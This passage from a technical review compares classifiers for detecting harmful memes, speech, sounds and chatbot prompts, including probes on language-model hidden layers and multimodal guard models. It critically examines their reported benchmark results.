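UniSafe is a recent example of the simple shared-space design. Antar, Ador and colleagues (2026), in *UniSafe*, wanted one model that would still work when a picture failed to load or the text was missing. It scores a meme in four steps:

1. Frozen CLIP encoders turn the picture and the text into 512 numbers each, and the program normalises both vectors.
2. Two projectors, one for each modality, map these vectors into a shared space with 256 dimensions. Each projector has a hidden layer.
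3. The program averages the two projected vectors. If one part is missing, it uses the other part's vector alone.
4. A linear head and a sigmoid turn the result into a score.

During training, the program independently removes a meme's picture and text, each with a probability of 30%, and draws again if both are removed. The head therefore trains on both parts about 54% of the time, on the picture alone about 23% of the time, and on the text alone about 23% of the time. An alignment term in the loss penalises the squared distance between the projected vectors of the picture and the text.

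The projectors are nonlinear, but each processes only one part. Writing them as *P*<sub>picture</sub> and *P*<sub>text</sub>, the total is

½ *w*·*P*<sub>picture</sub>(*u*) + ½ *w*·*P*<sub>text</sub>(*v*) + *b*

Averaging still adds up two separate votes, so UniSafe can't solve the tumbleweed example either. Antar and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may do worse when the right label depends on a conflict between the text and the picture.

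They tested UniSafe on the 500 development memes because their copy of the dataset had no test set labels. The table gives AUROC averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Both parts | Picture only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSafe | 0.687 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| UniSafe without the alignment term | 0.687 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| UniSafe without random removal | 0.689 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| A separate model for each case | 0.685 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
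| Concatenation, with zeros for a missing part | 0.684 | 0.646 | 0.645 |

The alignment term made no material difference. Random removal helped a little when only the picture was available, and hardly at all when only the text was. All these differences are small for a test of 500 memes, where an AUROC near 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.024. The variation between training runs doesn't capture that error. UniSafe's practical advantage is that one model replaces three without a measurable loss.

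The picture-only score probably overstates how well UniSafe works without text. The memes have their captions printed on them, and CLIP can recognize some printed words, so removing the separate text input doesn't remove all the text. That may be why UniSafe scores 0.651 with the picture alone, while picture-only models in 2020 scored 0.52 to 0.57 on the development set.

The result for separate models is more surprising because, when both parts are present, that system uses a neural network on the concatenated vectors. The network can represent interactions between the parts, but it still did no better than averaging. Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026) found a similar result in *GatedCLIP*. Their system also uses frozen CLIP vectors, but the weights it gives the picture and the text vary from meme to meme. Those weights depend on both parts, so the system isn't additive, yet it scored only 0.66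 on a development set of the same size.

Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.49 for a linear head on plain averaged CLIP vectors. Additivity alone can't explain a score that low, since UniSafe is additive too. A fault in training seems more likely.

The choice of encoder may matter more than the fusion method. Kumar and Nandakumar's concatenation models scored 0.77 to 0.79 on 500 development memes, about nine points above Antar and colleagues' version. Kumar and Nandakumar used a larger CLIP model, although other training details differed. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) found the same pattern in a large comparison on misleading posts. Changing the image encoder moved AUROC by 7.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for changing the fusion method.

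### When the text is missing

Missing text is a realistic problem, because software often has to read the words from the picture. Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues tested three text-recognition programs on memes about COVID-19 and US politics and found word error rates of 52% to 81% (*Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, 2026).

Their own method passes CLIP's picture and text vectors through the same small network, one at a time, whereas UniSafe has a separate projector for each. The network produces totals for each part, and the program adds them, so their method is additive too. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, on the COVID-19 memes when only some of the test memes have text.

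| Method | All have text | 70% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, each part separately | 78.7 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 61.0 |
| Same team's network on fused vectors | 80.8 | 66.8 | 56.3 | 17.3 |
| MOMENTA, an earlier fusion system | 80.8 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 43.0 |

Fusing the vectors raises the score by about two points when all the text is present, but the score falls sharply when most of the text is missing. Some of the drop may come from a shift in the totals, like the one the modality gap can cause, rather than from worse ranking. AUROC doesn't show such shifts, so an operator who uses UniSafe should check the threshold separately for posts with a missing part.

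The table also doesn't show that fusion is inherently fragile, because Breiteneder and colleagues don't describe training the fused version with missing text. Antar and colleagues trained their concatenation model with parts removed at random, and its AUROC fell only from 0.684 to about 0.645 when either part was missing. Random removal during training is therefore worth trying before giving up on fusion. The two teams used different memes and measures, so their results don't show which method is better.

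### The best results and human performance

The strongest systems train the embedding space on memes. In *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP-based systems weren't sensitive enough to the subtle differences that decide whether a meme is hateful. Their method, RGCL, pulls each meme's vector towards that of a similar meme with the same label and pushes it away from that of one with the opposite label. This should move hateful memes further from their benign confounders.

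Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, applied the same contrastive training to Qwen2VL-7B, a model that reads the picture and text together. They first fine-tuned the model on labelled memes, then froze it and trained a small network to turn its output into embeddings, pulling some together and pushing others apart. A logistic regression head decides whether a meme is hateful.

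In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the SafeVision team) report the highest accuracy with a method called ProKDA. They used GPT-4o to look up topics on Wikipedia and write an explanation of each training meme. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to produce these explanations, next to answer yes or no, and finally gave it more training on the memes for which it made its least confident predictions.

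| System | How it combines picture and text | AUROC | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSafe (development set) | Averaging | 0.687 | 58.3 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | Separate encoders | 0.798 | 72.0 |
| Hate-CLIPper | Products | 0.855 | 76.1 |
| RGCL | CLIP-based, space trained on memes | 0.870 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | Joint encoding | 0.863 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2VL-7B, Mei and colleagues' method | Joint encoding, space trained on memes | 0.911 | 82.1 |
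| ProKDA | Joint encoding with background knowledge | Not reported | 83.5 |
| Trained annotators | | 0.827 | 84.7 |

ProKDA is about one point below the annotators, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 test memes. Accuracy is a fairer comparison with people than AUROC, because the human AUROC that Kumar and Nandakumar cite probably comes from yes-or-no or similarly coarse judgements, which can't rank memes as finely as a model's scores can.

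These results depend on training, not just model size. Without training on memes, the model behind ProKDA classified only 63.4% correctly, and GPT-4o scored 65.0% in Mei and colleagues' test. Training ProKDA's model on yes-or-no labels raised its accuracy to 75.6%, and having it learn the explanations first raised that to 81.9%. Even the finished system misses some memes that depend on an unstated association, such as one that shows people with intellectual disabilities in a kitchen, with a caption about making "vegetable soup".

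The best systems are also closely fitted to the benchmark. One of Mei and colleagues' models had an AUROC of 0.897 after training on Hateful Memes. When they trained it on COVID-19 memes instead and had it classify Hateful Memes by finding similar labelled examples, it scored only 0.742.

UniSafe's AUROC is 22 points below that of the best system in the table. Averaging probably accounts for only part of that gap, because the systems also differ in their encoders and in whether those encoders were trained on memes. Kumar and Nandakumar provide the fairest test of fusion alone, in which products beat concatenation by two to six points. The general design of a vector followed by a small head does not explain the gap, because Mei and colleagues' best model also uses it. That model's vector comes from an encoder that processes the picture and words together and was trained on labelled memes.

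If scores for hateful and harmless memes were normally distributed with equal spread, a filter with UniSafe's AUROC would catch about 5% of the hateful memes at a false positive rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.911 would catch about a third. Ordinary uploads should be easier to classify than these deliberately difficult memes, but an operator still shouldn't rely on averaged vectors to find harm that depends on the combination of picture and text. An operator could reasonably score the picture and the text separately, which also works when one is missing, and add a model that encodes them together for posts that contain both.

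## Detecting harmful speech and sound

A voice message combines words, a voice and background noise, and any of these can make it harmful. The annotators' guidelines for MuTox, the speech dataset by Costa-jussà and colleagues, include the sentence "it would be a shame if something happened to your family". This could express sympathy or a threat, and a listener may need to hear the tone to tell which. A recording of a gunshot followed by a scream may contain no words to transcribe. The speaker matters too, because a sexual sentence spoken in a child's voice is a different kind of harm.

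In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) labelled 32,561 English clips by where the harm lies. Of the 16,232 harmful clips, 43% are harmful only in their words, 41% only in their delivery and 16% in both. These shares are weak evidence about real uploads, because the team deliberately generated speech with harmless words and a disturbing delivery.

### What each kind of encoder captures

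SONAR, an embedding space from Meta, represents what a sentence means. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, first trained a text encoder for 200 languages that gives translations of a sentence similar vectors. They then trained speech encoders to reproduce those vectors. If *S*(*a*) is the vector for a recording and *T*(*t*) is the vector for its transcript, the loss is

‖*S*(*a*) − *T*(*t*)‖²

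The text encoder stays fixed, so if one person whispers "come here" and another screams it, both recordings have the same target. The loss is lowest when their vectors are identical, so training penalizes any trace of the scream. Training also moves speech vectors directly onto text vectors, which leaves little room for a modality gap.

*Seamless* (2023), from Meta's speech translation project, confirms that SONAR is tuned to represent only meaning. It describes an extension with a second vector for properties such as rhythm and intonation, trained so that the recording can be reconstructed from the two vectors together. A safety team could feed both vectors to its classifier head.

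The speech encoders capture even meaning less precisely than the text encoder does. In one test, the model had to pick out a sentence's English translation from among altered versions, such as one with a different name or number. Duquenne and colleagues report error rates of 12.3% for spoken French and 24.6% for spoken Russian. For written French and Russian sentences from a closely related test set, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%.

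CLAP and similar models match recordings to written descriptions, so they represent a dog's bark or breaking glass well. *MAEB* (2026), a benchmark of more than 50 audio models, found that such models excel at classifying environmental sounds but score near chance on multilingual speech. Models trained on speech showed the opposite pattern. An operator who needs to detect both spoken threats and gunshots should therefore test an encoder on each, and may need two encoders.

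### MuTox

Costa-jussà and colleagues collected labels for 20,000 short clips in English, 20,000 in Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Annotators counted profanity, hate speech, pornographic language and threats or bullying as toxic. They found toxicity in 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish ones.

The classifier passes SONAR's 1,024 numbers through layers of 512 and 128 units to produce a single score. The team also gave it the SONAR vectors of automatic transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. This is the cleanest available comparison of audio with transcripts, because both use the same classifier and embedding space. The table shows the AUROC for five languages, with the hours of transcribed speech that Duquenne and colleagues list for the original SONAR encoders and for Whisper.

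| Language | Hours, SONAR | Hours, Whisper | AUROC, audio | AUROC, transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,000 | 438,000 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 1,500 | 11,000 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| French | 2,100 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Russian | 260 | 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Swahili | 360 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Average of all 30 languages | | | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude that MuTox performs on par with transcription followed by a text classifier, while covering far more languages. The average over 30 languages supports this. But MuTox scores slightly lower than Detoxify, an existing text classifier, on the seven languages Detoxify can handle, averaging 0.72 from audio against Detoxify's 0.76 from transcripts.

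Results differ widely between languages. Transcripts give clearly better results than audio in English and Russian, where Whisper had far more training data than SONAR, but are no better than audio in Swahili, where Whisper had much less. Five languages are too few to establish a rule, and Dutch doesn't obviously fit the pattern, with 0.87 from audio and 0.76 from transcripts. The low English and Spanish scores may also reflect harder test clips. For most other languages, the team looked for the sentences that existing filters scored as most toxic and filled the rest of the set at random, which probably made the two classes easier to separate.

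A head trained only on English and Spanish performed unevenly on recordings in the other 28 languages, with AUROCs from 0.60 in Italian to 0.88 in Finnish. The average was 0.77, compared with 0.80 when training used labels from those languages.

The gap between audio and transcripts can be much wider at a fixed threshold than in AUROC. When the team set the threshold so that 40% of flags in English were correct, the head caught 67% of toxic clips from transcripts but only 23% from audio. In Spanish, it caught 74% from transcripts and 32% from audio. The paper reports that the version using transcripts doubled the F1 of a wordlist filter, from 0.19 to 0.38.

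The test favours transcripts in one respect, because the team used text classifiers to choose which clips to label. A clip with harmless words and a menacing tone was unlikely to be selected. Since SONAR discards most of the tone, MuTox mainly compares two ways of recovering the words. The scores from audio and from transcripts correlate at 0.79, so the two versions make partly different mistakes. An operator who already runs both could try averaging their scores.

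### Text in training, audio in use

Roblox, a gaming platform with voice chat, uses text only to train its classifier. Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, start from Whisper's speech encoder and add a classification head. During training, a frozen text encoder embeds each clip's transcript, and the total loss is

*L* = α*L*<sub>classifier</sub> + (1 − α)*L*<sub>text</sub>

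The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second is a contrastive loss that pairs each clip with its own transcript. The best value of α was 0.1, which puts 90% of the weight on the contrastive loss. The text encoder is needed only during training.

The table gives average precision on the English test, out of 100. A classifier that ranked clips at random would score about the percentage of the test audio that belongs to the category.

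| Category | Share of test audio, % | Trained without text | Trained with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 64 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Racism | 11 | 66.3 | 77.3 |
| Bullying | 15 | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Dating and sexting | 12 | 35.4 | 37.9 |
| Average | | 58.2 | 62.8 |

The gain is largest for racism. It is only a few points for bullying and sexting, which remain hard to detect, probably because they depend less on particular words. In a single model for English, Spanish, French, German and Portuguese, the relative gain was 11% overall and reached 23% for bullying in German.

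Liu and colleagues could train their audio model on 4,080 hours of English speech because they used software to label it. A speech recogniser transcribed the audio and a text classifier labelled the transcripts, while people labelled the test clips. In effect, the model was trained to reproduce the output of this cascade of recogniser and classifier. Because the training labels were based on transcripts, no clip could be labelled harmful for its tone alone. Liu and colleagues compared the model only with the same model trained without text, so their results don't show whether it performs as well as the cascade.

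It should take less compute, though, because the classifier needs only one pass through the speech encoder, while a recogniser like Whisper generates a transcript one token at a time.

### False positives when speakers mention a group

Text classifiers often flag harmless sentences that mention a minority, because minorities appear often in the abusive comments used for training. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, asked whether audio reduces this problem. They relabelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox for toxicity and for any mention of gender, sexuality, religion, ethnicity, disability or social class. Three annotators per language labelled each clip, and all three initially agreed on toxicity for only 66% of clips. They then reviewed disagreements individually and discussed any that remained.

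The team compared MuTox on audio, MuTox on transcripts, Detoxify and the wordlist, with thresholds chosen to give similar precision on validation data. Overall, when a clip mentioned a group, MuTox's false positive rate rose on transcripts but fell on audio. With transcripts, MuTox flagged harmless clips that mentioned women or Muslims more often than harmless clips that mentioned no group. With audio, it didn't, and it flagged none of the harmless clips that mentioned Muslims. Both versions had higher false positive rates for clips that mentioned Black people, and the highest rates for clips that mentioned White people, but the increases were smaller with audio.

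Weaker detection explains part of the reduction in bias that Bell and colleagues attribute to access to speech. The audio version had the lowest F1 of the four systems, and at the same precision, a filter that catches fewer toxic clips also flags fewer harmless ones. In the earlier English test, where 17% of clips were toxic and 40% of flags were correct, recalls of 23% and 67% correspond to false positive rates of 7% and 20%.

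That calculation can't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions when a clip mentioned a group, and this opposite movement is the better evidence for the team's conclusion. But Detoxify, which had no access to the audio, also had a low rate that fell further when speakers mentioned groups. Neither Detoxify nor the audio version flagged any of the 48 clips that annotators couldn't settle. So audio can't be necessary for avoiding this bias. The study reports no significance tests, and some of its groups probably contain few clips.

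The team also corrected the transcripts by hand, since 21% had errors. The corrections improved overall performance slightly but barely changed the false positive rate for clips that mention groups. So for English and Spanish, retraining the classifier is more likely to reduce this bias than using a better speech recogniser.

### Choosing between a cascade and direct audio

Shanbhogue and colleagues tested Gemini Embedding 2 on spoken search queries. Embedding the audio directly scored higher than using transcripts, and the gap was larger when the query and the passage were in different languages. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct passage, or zero if that passage isn't in the top ten, and these scores are averaged.

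| Input | Same language | Different languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 73.58 | 67.55 | 70.40 |
| Audio | 75.58 | 72.56 | 73.99 |

The researchers attribute the gain partly to avoiding transcription errors that can't be corrected later, such as "recognize speech" becoming "wreck a nice beach". An audio vector can preserve the ambiguity. They also credit intonation and emphasis, but the test doesn't separate the effect of these from that of the words. More importantly, success at retrieval may not carry over to detecting harm, because a question and its answer share a topic, while a threat may differ from a harmless remark by one word or only in tone. The result is a reason for operators to test embedding audio directly, but it doesn't show how many harmful recordings this would catch.

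The quality of the recogniser can matter more than the choice of design. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) tested spoken descriptions of objects in aerial and satellite images. With a weak recogniser, the cascade found the right object 53.0% of the time, compared with 61.2% for direct speech on a matched training budget and 72.0% for the best direct version. A recogniser trained on speech from the same task raised the cascade to 80.8%, almost the 81.0% achieved with perfect text. The weak recogniser's mistakes were concentrated on words that decided the answer, such as "upper-left". In moderation, a recogniser could make similar mistakes on slurs and slang for drugs. However, the test used a closed vocabulary, which made it easier than open conversation.

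Speech recognition errors can make a text classifier miss harmful speech. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 95% on perfect transcripts and always relies on one decisive word. If the recogniser gets that word wrong 10% of the time, recall falls to about 86%. Developers can reduce this loss by training on imperfect transcripts. Kang and colleagues converted written training examples to speech and back to text so that their classifier would learn from typical recognition errors. Its accuracy on spoken content rose from 90.2% to 93.6% on one test set and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another.

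A cascade also takes longer. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts the delay at 250 to 320 milliseconds for a small recogniser followed by a text moderator. That delay could be a problem for a voice assistant that must respond immediately, but it hardly matters for an uploaded podcast.

Either design may be unfair to speakers with some accents. Bell and colleagues cite research showing that recognisers transcribe some accents less accurately and that speech encoders also have accent biases. Their own test covers only the groups that speakers mention, so an operator would need to compare error rates between groups of speakers.

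A cascade is probably the better starting point for detecting harm in the words themselves, in languages with a good speech recogniser. It had higher recall in MuTox's English and Spanish tests, and human reviewers can read the transcript. Direct audio classification is worth testing where recognition is poor or delay matters. It is also the better choice for harm outside the words, because an ordinary transcript leaves most of it out.

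### Tone and delivery

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests whether a system's decisions change when a voice contains a cue that should change them. In 206 conditions with such a cue, a cascade responded almost identically to the recording and its transcript, with a shift of 0.01. Keeping hesitations and repetitions in the automatic transcript didn't help. Adding labels for emotions and sounds raised the shift to 0.06, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.11. Such labels can restore a little of what transcription removes, but only for cues that the labelling software recognises.

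Ba and colleagues trained a classifier on the delivery itself. They added two heads to wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder pretrained on unlabelled recordings. One head identifies whether the harm is in the words, the delivery or both, and the other identifies the type of harm. Among clips that were harmful only in delivery, the system correctly classified 92% of the sarcastic ones and 98% of both the frightening and the sexual ones. At identifying harmful delivery, it had an F1 of 83, compared with 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 1 for GPT-4o Audio.

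These scores probably overstate how well it would work on real speech. Of the 32,561 clips, 12,816 are synthetic. The team had a language model write harmless sentences and chose synthetic characters likely to deliver them disturbingly. A classifier trained on such clips can learn to recognise particular synthetic voices instead of menace or sexual tone. The general models weren't trained on such clips. Many platforms also wouldn't remove a post for sarcasm or a frightening voice.

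Ba and colleagues' system has a much smaller advantage on the simpler task of judging whether a clip is harmful. It was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for DeToxy, an earlier audio classifier trained on the same data, and 75.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Ba and colleagues then tested a version of their system on 2,035 clips from an older dataset, whose labels depend only on the words. The system caught 81% of the toxic clips and GPT-4o Audio caught 49%, but their balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on toxic and harmless clips, were closer, at 72.3% and 69.2%. These figures imply that the system wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless clips, compared with 10% for GPT-4o Audio. It would be unusable where nearly all recordings are harmless, unless its threshold were much higher.

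### Gunshots, screams and children's voices

Kang and colleagues' AudioGuard runs two classifiers in parallel. The first adds a small head to an encoder built to tell speakers apart. It detects children's voices, public figures and sounds such as gunfire, screams and forced entry. The second transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Rules then combine the scores. A rule might, for instance, block a clip only if the scores for a child's voice and sexual content both exceed their thresholds. An operator can add a rule without retraining either classifier, and the team didn't need recordings labelled for every combination of categories.

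On clips without speech, the system identified the type of danger 87.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for Gemini 3 and 72.0% for GPT-Audio. The size of this lead is uncertain because a second table in the paper gives the other two models only 57.3% and 45.2% on what should be the same measure. The team compared two speech-related encoders but did not test a CLAP-style one, although *MAEB*'s results suggest it would be a natural choice for gunshots and breaking glass.

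The lead is far larger on speech, where a system had to judge both the content and the speaker correctly. AudioGuard did so for 83.2% of clips and Gemini 3 for 35.7%. Gemini 3 judged the words almost as well (93.4% against AudioGuard's 93.6%), so nearly all of the difference comes from judging the speaker. When a clip imitated a public figure's voice, the system had to name that person. AudioGuard had trained on a list of more than 6,000 such people, while a general model like Gemini 3 had to produce the exact name. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3 would miss a child's voice as often.

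AudioGuard's accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 79.3% when Kang and colleagues mixed one of ten recordings of background noise into each clip. However, ten recordings are a narrow sample of the traffic, music and overlapping voices in real uploads.

The transcript classifier, trained only on English, had an F1 of 0.86 in English but between 0.56 and 0.69 in 16 other languages. The test speech for those languages was synthesized from machine translations, so natural conversation could be even harder to classify.

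A classifier can also detect a dangerous sound when nobody is in danger. A gunshot may come from a film, a video game or a news report, and may sound identical in each case. Kang and colleagues include such harmless recordings in their benchmark, but a game-streaming platform would have far more of them than a telephone helpline. The streaming platform would need a higher threshold for gunfire, or a rule that also requires a scream or threatening words.

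## Classifiers on the hidden layers of multimodal language models

Before a language model produces the first word of an answer, it computes a vector for every token of the prompt at each of its hidden layers, which lie between its input and its output. Developers can train a classification head, which researchers often call a probe, on those vectors instead of running a separate embedding model. This suits chatbot developers, who have to run the model on every prompt anyway.

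Verma and colleagues applied this idea to text, images and speech in OMNIGUARD. (The team renamed the paper *MULTIGUARD* (2025) for its conference publication but kept the system's name.)

### How OMNIGUARD works

Some layers suit this purpose better than others. Early layers mostly represent individual words, and the last ones prepare the next word of output. Verma and colleagues wanted a layer where a sentence and its translation, or a picture and its caption, have similar vectors. They score each layer on *N* matching pairs, where *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the vector of one item and *l*<sub>*i*</sub> that of its match:

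U-Score = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> cos(*e*<sub>*i*</sub>, *l*<sub>*i*</sub>) − (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> cos(*e*<sub>*i*</sub>, *l*<sub>*j*</sub>)

The U-Score is the average cosine similarity of matching pairs minus that of mismatched pairs. Suppose matching pairs average 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.90 at one layer, while at another they average 0.70 and 0.30. The U-Scores are 0.05 and 0.40, so the team would choose the second layer even though its similarities are lower.

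A high U-Score doesn't rule out a modality gap. In the earlier example, a matching text and picture had a cosine of 0.28 and an unrelated pair had −0.36. That gives a U-Score of 0.64, even though the texts and pictures lie in separate regions. A head trained on text could still give every picture the wrong score.

After choosing the layer, the team trains the head in three steps:

1. The language model processes each training prompt, and the program keeps the vectors from the chosen layer.
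2. The program averages the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt.
3. A network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units, learns to predict from the average whether the prompt is harmful. The language model itself doesn't change.

| Input | Language model | Chosen layer | Training data for the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 57 of 81 | 2,800 English prompts, converted to 37 languages and encodings |
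| Images | Molmo, 7 billion | 22 of 28 | 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless pairs of picture and question |
| Speech | LLaMA-Omni, 8 billion | 21 of 32 | The English prompts, read aloud by a speech synthesiser |

Each modality has its own language model and its own head, so the results don't show that one classifier can serve all three. Only the text version really tests transfer. Its head reached 81.9% accuracy on 36 languages and encodings missing from its training data. PolyGuard, a guard model the team fine-tuned on the same 37 languages and encodings, reached 75.1%. The image head trained on images and the speech head on speech, so neither had to rely on the alignment that the U-Score measures.

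Averaging the tokens could work less well for long prompts. If a harmful request takes up 20 of 2,000 tokens, it contributes only 1% of the average, although later tokens can pick up some of its content through attention. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that also summarises how AI developers screen prompts, reports that moving from short inputs to long ones was the hardest part of Google DeepMind's work on similar heads for Gemini.

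### Whether the layer matters

Verma and colleagues compared four layers of Llama on four collections of toxic and harmless text. Average accuracy was 73.4% at the layer chosen by the U-Score, 68.3% at layer 75, 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer, although the four scores printed for the last layer average 58.1%. Using a middle layer clearly helped, but the team didn't test neighbouring layers, so the U-Score may not have found the best one.

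Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, found the same pattern in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Linear heads that each read a single layer did best on the middle layers, with an F1 of about 79. Their system, SIREN, selects the most useful activations from every layer and combines them in a small network, which raised F1 by about eight points.

The last layer can still work well, though. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used only the last layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and reported F1 scores of 83 and 84 on two text benchmarks. SIREN used all the layers of that model and scored 83.8 and 82.9 on the same benchmarks. The two papers may compute F1 differently, but the similar scores suggest that a well-trained classifier head can make up for a worse layer.

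### Accuracy without harmless items

Verma and colleagues report an average accuracy of 86.2% over 53 natural languages, 88.3% on images and 93.1% on speech. Accuracy normally covers both harmful and harmless items. If a test contains only harmful items, accuracy equals recall, and a filter that flags everything scores 100%.

Most of these tests seem to contain no harmless items. A baseline classifier from the HarmBench project scored 0.22% or less on nine of the 13 text collections. It must have flagged almost nothing, and it would have scored higher if those collections had held a noticeable share of harmless text. On the other four, it scored between 39% and 50%, as a filter that flags almost nothing would on a mixed collection. The table compares OMNIGUARD with PolyGuard, which has seven billion parameters and was trained on 1.91 million examples.

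| Text collection | OMNIGUARD, % correct | PolyGuard, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with only harmful items, average | 90.9 | 73.4 |
| Thai tweets | 68.7 | 70.5 |
| Ukrainian posts | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| Jigsaw comments, translated | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| Toxic Text, translated | 75.1 | 76.5 |

OMNIGUARD leads by almost 18 points where every item is harmful but trails slightly on all four mixed collections. About half of Toxic Text is harmless, so 75% accuracy means recall exceeds the false positive rate by only about 50 percentage points. If recall was 88%, as on the other translated collections, the head wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless texts. Toxic comments differ from harmful requests, so recall and the false positive rate could both be lower. Either way, a chatbot developer couldn't use this head at its default threshold when most prompts are harmless.

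OMNIGUARD's advantage in recall comes from rare languages and disguised text. PolyGuard caught more harmful text in widely used languages (94.5% against OMNIGUARD's 88.3%) but less in rare ones (79.2% against 85.6%). On text disguised with simple encodings, PolyGuard caught 21.3% and OMNIGUARD 73.1%. AegisGuard, an older guard model run in a strict setting, caught 83.2% of the disguised text, but a strict filter can score well on such a test by treating anything unreadable as harmful.

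The image result has the same problem. Zhu, Wen and colleagues, who built the other OmniGuard, treat MM-SafetyBench, one of Verma and colleagues' image tests, as containing only unsafe items. The baseline LlavaGuard scored exactly zero on four of the five collections that hide a request in a picture of text, so those four can't contain many harmless items either. The 88.3% figure is therefore close to pure recall over 11 tests.

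The head flagged only 0.4% of the items in one collection of disguised text that Molmo apparently can't read, so it doesn't flag every picture. But all 517 harmless training examples came from one test of general abilities, while the harmful ones came from two collections of attacks. The head could therefore have learned to tell these sources apart instead of recognising harm, and the tests would not reveal this.

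Only one of the nine speech tests, a spoken version of the Jigsaw comments, clearly includes harmless items. Accuracy on this test was 82.0%, the lowest of the nine. The text version of OMNIGUARD scored 93.2% on the same comments in written English. If recall was 94%, the average on the other eight tests, the speech head wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless comments.

The team also used one speech synthesiser, Kokoro, for the training recordings and most of the tests. The head was therefore tested mostly on clear speech from voices like those in its training data. Results could be very different for a user with a poor microphone, a strong accent or a television in the background.

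### Harm or phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give a reason to take the missing harmless items seriously. They trained heads on the last layer of seven language models, using harmless instructions from one dataset and harmful ones from another. The heads correctly classified over 98% of new items from the same datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets.

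The researchers then replaced the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something harmless and kept the sentence structure. The heads still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When the team rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The heads also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The heads had evidently learned typical phrasing and vocabulary, and a simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well on the original datasets.

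These findings don't apply directly to OMNIGUARD's text head, which uses a middle layer and takes both harmful and harmless prompts from one dataset, but they do apply to how the team trained the image head. They also cast doubt on a test in which OMNIGUARD's accuracy at detecting prompts in an unfamiliar disguise rose from about 50% to nearly 100% with fewer than five examples. The harmful items in that test were requests from one dataset and the harmless ones were comments from another, so the head may have learned to tell requests from comments.

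### Guard models that explain their verdicts

Unlike the system from Verma's team, OmniGuard (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, December 2025) is a single guard model that handles all four modalities. It outputs a verdict, the type of violation and an explanation. *GUARDREASONER-OMNI* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a model of the same name that reasons before it answers. The model first covered text, images and video, and a later revision added audio. The team trained it on written reasoning, then rewarded it for correct verdicts on items where its answers had varied.

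The largest current versions both start from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with seven billion parameters. The table gives their F1 scores, out of 100, on benchmarks that both teams used.

| Benchmark | Content | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Text | 58.2 | 76.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Text | 81.1 | 71.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Text | 84.0 | 86.5 |
| WildGuard | Text | 78.6 | 88.5 |
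| UnsafeBench | Images | 72.2 | 81.7 |
| VLGuard | Images | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| LlavaGuard | Images | 73.5 | 71.1 |

Neither model is better on every test. The teams' test procedures clearly differed, since their scores for Llama Guard 3 disagree by 3 to 11 points on the four text benchmarks. Zhu, Wen and colleagues list the same number of training and test pictures for each image collection (8,109 for UnsafeBench). This may be a misprint, but if they tested on training pictures, their image scores are too high.

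GuardReasoner-Omni's average of 92.4 for images can also mislead, because it gives more weight to larger benchmarks, and nearly half of the items come from one collection of pictures with text on which the model scored 99.6. On the three image collections in the table, it scored between 71 and 82.

OmniGuard does much worse on real speech than on synthetic speech. On English clips from MuTox, it had an F1 of 43.7 and an accuracy of 75.4%. If 16% of the test clips were toxic, as in the full English collection, it caught about 60% of the toxic clips and wrongly flagged 22% of the others. At that rate, a filter that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 84%. OmniGuard's F1 on synthetic speech was 87.8, and this gap is another reason to distrust results from synthesised voices.

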